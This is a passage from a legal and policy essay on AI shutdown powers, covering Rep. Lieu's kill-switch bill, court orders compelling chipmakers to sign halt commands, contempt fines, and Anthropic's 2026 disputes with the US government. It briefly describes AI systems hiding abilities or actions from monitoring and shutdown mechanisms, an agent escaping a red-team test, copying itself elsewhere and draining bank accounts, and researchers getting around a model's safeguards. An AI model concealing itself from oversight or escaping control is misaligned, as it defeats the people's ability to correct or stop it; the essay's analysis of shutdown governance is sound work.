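- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a mechanism meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

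Only the second kind requires harm, so a model that concealed one action from its monitor could trigger an order before it had hurt anyone. But a well-founded fear that a model might soon do so would not be enough, even though the sponsors' announcement refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach that preceded the bill began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the exception stopped applying once the agent escaped, because the environment was no longer controlled. That argument is weaker because the exception also covers "other structured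 testing", which the bill does not define.

### Forty-eight hours to object

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm to the secretary that it had obeyed. Officials would then check that it had, inspecting the site if necessary.

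The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but its petition "does not stay such order", so the system would have to stay off in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal.

The company would also have 60 days to ask the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the secretary's answer, so it could ask the court on the first day to suspend the order. Judges can normally do that when a challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that no later ruling could repair. A company losing customers every hour could probably show such harm, but it would be asking the judges to overrule an emergency national security decision with very little time to study it.

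A company that broke the bill's ordinary rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that violated the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either. At the higher rate:

25 days × $20 million = $500 million

This equals the smallest annual revenue from an AI system that would bring a company under the bill.

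### Would the bill cover a chipmaker?

A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one. It must make that AI system available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US market prices for cloud computing.

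A company that only sells accelerators appears to meet none of the three conditions. Its customers operate the AI systems, it delivers hardware rather than a hosted service, and its revenue comes from chips, not from access to a model.

The bill's definition of an AI system includes "hardware", which government lawyers might cite, but it covers only hardware that "operates autonomously" by using AI. That describes a self-driving car better than the chip inside it, because an accelerator runs AI software without depending on AI to operate.

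NVIDIA is a more complicated case because it also publishes AI models and offers online access to them. If one of those models passed the cost and revenue thresholds, NVIDIA would become a covered entity and would have to maintain the ability to shut down its own AI system. The bill would still not require it to be able to stop a customer's model from running on chips the customer had bought.

The secretary could widen the bill's reach only by "updating" the definitions of a covered entity and covered technology by rule. The same 90-day deadline applies to that rule, and the secretary would have to revisit the definitions every year. The factors to consider include what AI systems can do, how companies release them and the cost to small businesses. Adding chipmakers would require a very broad reading of "update". Judges would decide for themselves whether the bill allowed it, because the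 Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

The bill is also weakest where a chip halt would be most useful. An article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anybody can download, modify and run on their own machines. Lieu called this a difficult problem because a company cannot fix a model after releasing it onto the internet. If thieves ran a downloaded model on 500 accelerators, there might be no covered entity that the secretary could order to switch it off. The chipmaker might still be able to stop the chips, but the bill would not let the secretary order it to.

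By late November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The emergency button bills

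A different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. It appears to be the bill numbered S. 5417. The day before Kennedy brought it to the Senate floor, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect it or two other AI bills to advance.

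On 16 September 2026 Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. In WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, and wanted a debate that included people who work in the industry. Kennedy said his fellow Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything.

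Eight days later Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill with the same name in the House. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, also describes a requirement for AI developers to install an emergency kill switch.

The Kennedy and Kean bills would therefore require AI developers to build a halt mechanism. A chipmaker is not an AI developer in the ordinary sense, and a developer could comply with a control in its own software, without the chipmaker's signature. Neither sponsor describes a duty to sign a halt command for accelerators.

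### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the American proposals aimed at chips. Members of Congress introduced it in 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Companies would have to verify that exported chips were still in authorised places and tell the government if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

One method of locating a chip is to time a signal sent to it and back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by campaigners for the bill, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles and describes prototypes already working on NVIDIA's H100. Companies could add the feature with a software update. The bill allows in-person inspections instead for data centres with no outside network connection.

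The clause the campaigners quote prevents anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than their claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. On that wording alone, a maker could still add a stop function voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in a different law.

So the bill would create neither a duty to build a halt nor a duty to sign one. It might still affect a dispute over a halt order, because a chipmaker could cite the clause as evidence that Congress had considered kill switches and chosen not to require them. Orenstein accepted that kind of argument in Brooklyn. The argument would carry much more weight if the bill became law. The location checks could also help the chipmaker, because officials who know where the chips are can more easily go and cut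 the power themselves.

### California's order

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI that called for a panel of experts to develop safety measures, though headlines described it as a kill switch (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). A kill switch might not be technically feasible, according to Kay (2026) in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*.

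According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the recommendations, published on 18 November, include a state power to shut down AI agents in an emergency. The report describes this power as a system of interventions at several levels instead of one switch. Companies would also have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek compared requiring a kill switch to requiring businesses to have fire extinguishers.

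For now, California's order does not require anyone to build or sign a halt command. If the state turns the recommendations into law, the interventions they call for at several levels could in principle include the chips. NVIDIA has its headquarters in California, so the state's courts could easily exercise jurisdiction over it.

Congress might limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not mention a shutdown power, so that power might survive while the 48-hour reporting rule did not. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

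### Who decides, and when?

Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's bill, the most detailed of the American proposals, answers these questions only in part.

It is clearest about who decides. The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but could act without their agreement or a judge's. British ministers need a judge's approval before they give a notice, and in 2016 the FBI had to persuade Pym before it could demand anything of Apple. Asking a judge first takes time, though Pym signed her order on the day prosecutors applied for it. A legislature could reasonably require a judge's approval for a halt,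 except in emergencies when even a few hours would be too long.

The bill limits what an order could shut off by requiring the action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement. Under the bill, only the company could petition against an order. A hospital that depended on the company's model might receive a warning but could not petition.

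The bill specifies what must happen before an order, but it sets no expiry date for the order and no test for when the company may restart its system. A company could obey within minutes, and its system could then stay shut down for months while the case went through the courts.

These gaps would be more serious in a law about chips, because a halt command for a popular accelerator could stop work at many unrelated companies. Such a law would need to set an expiry date for each halt and give the chips' owners a way to appeal.

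### What a statute would change

Much of the 2016 dispute was about what Congress's silence meant. A law that clearly required chipmakers to sign halt commands would end that argument. The government would no longer need the All Writs Act, so a judge would not have to ask whether an order resembled one from 1789. The *New York Telephone* factors, which guide judges using a general power, would lose most of their importance because Congress would already have decided that a chipmaker was close enough to the matter and that the burden was acceptable. The company could still argue that officials had exceeded the statute or acted without good reason.

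To have that effect, the law would need to require a chipmaker both to build a stop function and to sign halt commands. If it required only the stop function, the government would still need authority to make the company use it, probably from the All Writs Act. A duty only to sign would achieve little on chips without a stop function.

The constitutional objections would remain, though a statute would weaken some of them. Requiring chipmakers to build a stop function into future chips would resemble a safety standard, which courts rarely treat as forced speech. Requiring them to write halt firmware for chips already sold would be closer to the order Apple fought. A chipmaker could still argue that its signature expresses approval, but under a statute the government could rely on Congress's judgment as well as its own, as it did in the TikTok case.

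The main dispute would probably be over due process. Under Lieu's bill, a company would have to obey first and object afterwards. The government could cite the 1908 poultry case to defend that sequence when an AI system was attacking banks. That defense would be harder to make if the halt lasted for months, or if it stopped chips whose owners had no connection with the attack and no right to a hearing. Those owners could also claim compensation for their losses.

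A statute that covered AI companies but not chipmakers would have a mixed effect. Suppose Congress passed Lieu's bill as it stands, and a covered company lost control of its model and could not obey the secretary's order. The bill would let the attorney general sue the company in a federal trial court for "appropriate relief". A halt order under the All Writs Act now lacks an existing case to serve, and that lawsuit could supply one. The government could then ask the judge to make the chipmaker help, as a judge made the telephone company help the FBI in 1976.

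The chipmaker would reply that Congress had now studied AI shutdowns, listed who must be able to carry them out, and left chipmakers off the list. It could infer from a law about stopping AI systems that Congress chose not to give it this duty, whereas Apple in 2016 had to draw that kind of inference from CALEA, a wiretap law passed 13 years before the first iPhone. A judge might still side with the government if the chip had a built-in halt, because a short signed command would serve Congress's purpose. An order to write new firmware would be harder to defend, because it would give the chipmaker a duty to build that Congress had given only to others.

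## Could a chipmaker refuse, and for how long?

Apple resisted Pym's order for 42 days without disobeying it, because the order was effectively on hold. A chipmaker told to stop accelerators in the middle of an attack might have an hour to respond. It could ask a court to cancel the order, or ignore it and accept the penalties. Its engineers might decline to do the work. It could also have designed its chips years earlier so that its signature alone could not stop them.

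### Challenging an order and defying it

A company that thinks an order is unlawful can ask the judge to withdraw it, and can appeal if she won't. It must obey in the meantime, unless the judge or a higher court suspends the order. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers had marched in defiance of an Alabama judge's injunction, and the Court upheld their contempt convictions without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional. The Court said they should have challenged the injunction before marching.

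The Court recognized a narrow exception in *Maness v. Meyers* (1975). It refused to punish a lawyer who had advised his client to withhold potentially self-incriminating material, partly because an appeal cannot always "unring the bell" once a secret is out. A chipmaker could similarly argue that an appeal might not undo the effects of a halt. But *Maness* depended on the right against self-incrimination, so it would be a risky basis for disobeying an order.

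Judges enforce their orders through contempt. Civil contempt puts pressure on the company, through mounting fines or by jailing an executive, until it complies. Criminal contempt punishes the disobedience afterwards, even if the company has given in by then. Lavabit's $5,000 a day would hardly trouble a large chipmaker, but a judge can go much higher. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington fined Twitter for missing a deadline to produce records from Donald Trump's account. She set the fine at $50,000 for the first day and doubled it each day. Twitter finished on the third day and owed $350,000:

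$50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000 = $350,000

An appeals court upheld Twitter's fine for delaying compliance with a search warrant, although Twitter had wanted the courts to settle its objection to the accompanying secrecy order first. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. On that schedule, a chipmaker that refused an order for two weeks would owe about $819 million, which NVIDIA could pay. After four weeks it would owe over $13 trillion, more than any company could pay.

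Fines like these would make a company comply in a dispute over stored records, which will still exist a week later. They are less useful in an emergency. If the government needs the chips to stop within an hour, a company can defeat the order by refusing for one day and paying $50,000. The threat of criminal contempt, or of liability for any resulting damage, would probably do more to persuade its executives.

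### Engineers who decline

On 17 March 2016, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers were discussing what they would do if the company lost. More than half a dozen current and former employees told the newspaper that some engineers might refuse the work and others might resign.

An order to a company also binds employees who know about it, so an engineer who stayed at Apple and secretly sabotaged GovtOS would have risked contempt, though one who resigned ordinarily would not have. Joseph DeMarco, a former prosecutor who had filed a brief supporting the government, said Apple would be excused if every engineer able to write the code quit and Apple could prove it. He considered both conditions doubtful.

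Resignations would do most to delay a halt that required new firmware, because few people know a chip's firmware well enough to change it safely in a hurry. A built-in halt needs only the handful of people who can operate the signing system, and the company could train substitutes in advance. With expiring licences, a walkout could stop the chips even without a court order, because the licence server might eventually fail if nobody replaced the staff who ran it.

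### How Apple hardened the iPhone

A court will not normally punish a company for failing to do something impossible, unless the company created the impossibility to avoid complying with the order. Apple has since made a second GovtOS much harder to use. On newer iPhones, a feature called Sealed Key Protection makes the keys that unlock the owner's data depend on the installed operating system and its security settings. Replacing that system without the owner's authorisation makes the keys unavailable, even if Apple signed the replacement. Phones released since late 2020 also count wrong passcodes in a separate secure chip, which erases the secret needed to unlock the data when the count reaches its limit. A program like GovtOS, running on the main processor, could not switch that off.

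Apple also countered the tools that police bought as an alternative to its help. Since 2018, iPhones have by default blocked data connections through the charging port after an hour locked. Since 2024, they have also restarted themselves after about three days locked, which returns their data to its most protected state.

After a gunman killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. Apple gave the FBI data from iCloud but would not build a way into the phones, and the government never took Apple to court. The FBI got into the phones on its own after about four months.

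A chipmaker would find this harder to copy. An iPhone can protect its data even from software signed by Apple, because that software also needs the passcode. Halting a chip requires no secret from its owner, since any firmware that stops it from computing is enough. To make itself unable to halt its chips, the maker would have to build them to accept new firmware only with the owner's approval, checked in hardware. No US law appears to forbid that, and NVIDIA's 2025 statement against kill switches suggests that the company would have a motive. The drawback is that the maker also couldn't force a security repard on a customer who neglected to install it. The maker would have to decide before an emergency, because a company that removed its ability after receiving an order would risk being held in contempt of court.

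### What a court can do in a day

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, by up to 14 more, unless the other side agrees to a longer extension. In the bank-theft example, a judge could restrain the operator of the 500 accelerators and use the All Writs Act to order the chipmaker to help that same afternoon. Prosecutors got their restraining order against the Coreflood botnet about as fast.

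The chipmaker's emergency remedy is a stay, which would suspend the order to sign. In deciding whether to grant one, judges consider the company's chances of winning, the harm it faces, and how a delay would affect other people and the public. Courts can act quickly. In *A.A.R.P.*, the Supreme Court temporarily stopped the deportations at about one in the morning, hours after the detainees' lawyers applied.

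Courts can also take weeks to rule on a request to suspend a government order. On 11 March 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend a Defense Department decision labelling it a supply-chain risk. The judges refused 28 days later, on 8 April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The decision stayed in force throughout. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. If a chipmaker asked to suspend a halt order, the court would similarly weigh its customers' losses against officials' warnings of an attack. If the court refused, the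 company would have to sign, which would in practice decide the matter.

### What an appeal could not restore

If the chipmaker won its appeal, it could sign a command that restarted the chips. An interrupted training run could continue from its last saved copy and might lose only a few hours of work. Restarting the chips would not undo other losses, such as customers who had moved to a competitor or delays in hospital treatment. If the halt required new firmware, anyone who kept a copy of the signed file could use it again unless the repair also raised the chip's rollback limit.

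If the order turned out to be wrong, the owners might have nobody to recover their losses from. A private party that wants a restraining order usually has to put up money to cover such losses, but the federal rules exempt the US government. An appeals court might also find nothing left to decide once the halt was over, although the Supreme Court did not take that view in *New York Telephone*.

Refusing the halt may do equally permanent harm if the agent empties the accounts or copies itself elsewhere that night. When either decision could be an irreversible mistake, the judge can at least choose the one that would do less harm. She could easily justify halting 500 chips for 24 hours, with renewal only after a hearing, but not halting a million chips indefinitely.

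### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Two disputes in 2026 give some idea of how an AI company and the US government behave when the company says no. The first was over a contract with the Defense Department, which had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

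On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. That Act lets the president put national defence orders ahead of a company's other business. Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

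Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, District Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. Lin (2026) delayed its effect for seven days and said the department could still switch to other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. Gellis and Masnick (2026) reported that she made the injunction permanent and set the designation aside.

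The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute defines a supply-chain risk partly by whether someone might "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile sabotage. The majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

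Both results may be overturned. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the appeal on 2 April (Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief, 2026). Lin's August ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse expected them to agree because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

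So a company can openly refuse the US government and survive, but the penalty arrived in three days and the first final judgment took six months. The dispute differs from a demand for a signature because no court had ordered Anthropic to do anything, and the department could buy AI from someone else, as Hegseth pointed out. Officials who wanted a halt command would need the signature from that particular chipmaker.

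The D.C. Circuit's reading might also matter to a chipmaker because a built-in halt would give it something close to backdoor access. Officials first justified the California designation by saying that Anthropic had such access to models running on military systems, but they later backed away from this, and Lin found it undisputed that the company had none. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter important technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. On that view, a stop function that one department wanted for emergencies could lead another not to buy the chips. The maker could ease that concern by leaving the function out of chips it sold to the military, but then nobody could use it to stop a military system that went wrong.

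### Two models withdrawn in an evening

The second dispute lasted 19 days. Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its powerful Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused.

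An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order came later that afternoon, and users lost Fable by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm but mentions no deadline. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that the 90 minutes came with the written order, not the phone call. If so, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours.

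The Commerce Department's letter used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. The legal basis was doubtful because the department had said in three earlier advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic said it disagreed but was complying, and it called for a process set by statute.

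David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the White House's side of the dispute. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable. By then the company had promised to give the government early access to new models for testing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

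Anthropic resisted an informal request for most of a day, then obeyed a written directive in under five hours, although it thought the directive was mistaken and had at least a reasonable argument that it was unlawful. No judge was involved. This was much closer to the speed of an emergency halt than anything in the 2016 Apple dispute. But Anthropic was closing a service it could reopen, and it did not have to write or sign anything for machines it had sold. It also had good reason to expect that negotiating would be quicker than suing.

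The Commerce Department sent NVIDIA similar letters in 2022 and 2025 to restrict sales of particular chips to China. Those letters affected future sales but could not stop chips that customers already had. If chips needed expiring licences to run, and the department treated each renewal sent abroad as an export, it could forbid the renewals by letter, and the foreign chips would stop working within days as their licences expired. The maker could sue, but the chips would probably stop before a court ruled.

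### Orders from other countries

Apple warned in 2016 that other governments would follow the FBI's example. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple already answered China's requests for data, producing some in 74 percent of cases in the first half of 2015. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, responded in a declaration that the company had never built a backdoor for any government. Later events only weakly support Apple's prediction. Britain demanded access to encrypted data in 2025, but it acted under its own law and had no American precedent to copy.

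The problem is harder for a chipmaker, because a government may want to stop chips in another country. A US judge has power over a company based in California and could order it to sign there, wherever the chips are. The company would argue that Congress had not authorised orders with effects abroad. Microsoft made that argument about a 2013 warrant for emails stored in Ireland. It agreed to be held in contempt, without a fine, so that it could appeal, and it won in 2016. Two years later, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress changed the law and the Court dismissed the case. The dispute had lasted more than four years, and Microsoft did not have to hand over the emails while the courts considered it. A chipmaker could hardly expect the courts to allow such a long delay for a halt order.

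If a foreign government ordered NVIDIA to stop chips in the United States, American courts would be unlikely to enforce the order. But that government could fine the company's local subsidiary, ban its products or arrest its staff. In 2021, Apple and Google objected when the Russian authorities demanded that they remove an opposition voting app from their stores. After the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia, both companies removed the app in September, on the first day of the election.

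If two governments gave a chipmaker opposite orders, the design of the chips would largely decide which one got its way. Built-in halts and expiring licences both favour the government that wants the chips off. With a built-in halt, that government needs only one signature from the maker, and a contrary order comes too late once the chips have received it. With expiring licences, it only needs the maker not to renew them. Regional keys would reduce the danger of a foreign shutdown only while chips stayed in the region where they were sold. Buyers already worry about foreign control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied having.

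### Signing without an order

A chipmaker might be too willing to comply, whereas much of the legal argument since 2016 assumes that the company wants to refuse. A chipmaker depends on the government for export licences, and in August 2025 NVIDIA agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for them. That dependence could lead a chipmaker to agree to an official's informal request for a halt, even if the official never mentioned licences.

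The recent record is mixed. Anthropic turned down an informal request on 12 June. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company released the model in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI went along but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. After Fable's withdrawal, one person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored an informal request about Mythos, and that the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship.

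Apple may have been more accommodating in private than in court. Reuters reported in 2020 that the company had dropped a plan to fully encrypt iCloud backups after the FBI objected. One former employee said Apple did not want to "poke the bear" any more. Another thought Apple might have dropped the plan because customers would lock themselves out. Apple introduced the feature in 2022.

In a real emergency, a chipmaker that cooperated informally and signed at once might save lives. But nobody would test the request. Apple's refusal in 2016 led to briefs, expert declarations and eventually the discovery that the FBI had another way into the phone, none of which would have followed if Apple had quietly signed. The owners of the chips would know that their machines had stopped but perhaps not why, and if the maker had stopped them by not renewing a licence, it could call the lapse a technical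 fault.

A chipmaker has one selfish reason to insist on a court order. US law makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages someone else's computer without authorisation, and making a computer unavailable can count as damage. Unless its sales contracts allowed the halt, a maker that stopped customers' chips without an order could face prosecution or lawsuits, while an order would give it a strong defence. Before 2016, Apple's position on older iPhones was roughly to insist on an order. A chipmaker could adopt the same rule for halt commands and publish it, along with a count of the requests it received. Officials would then need to get an order from a judge, which took less than a day in the San Bernardino case.
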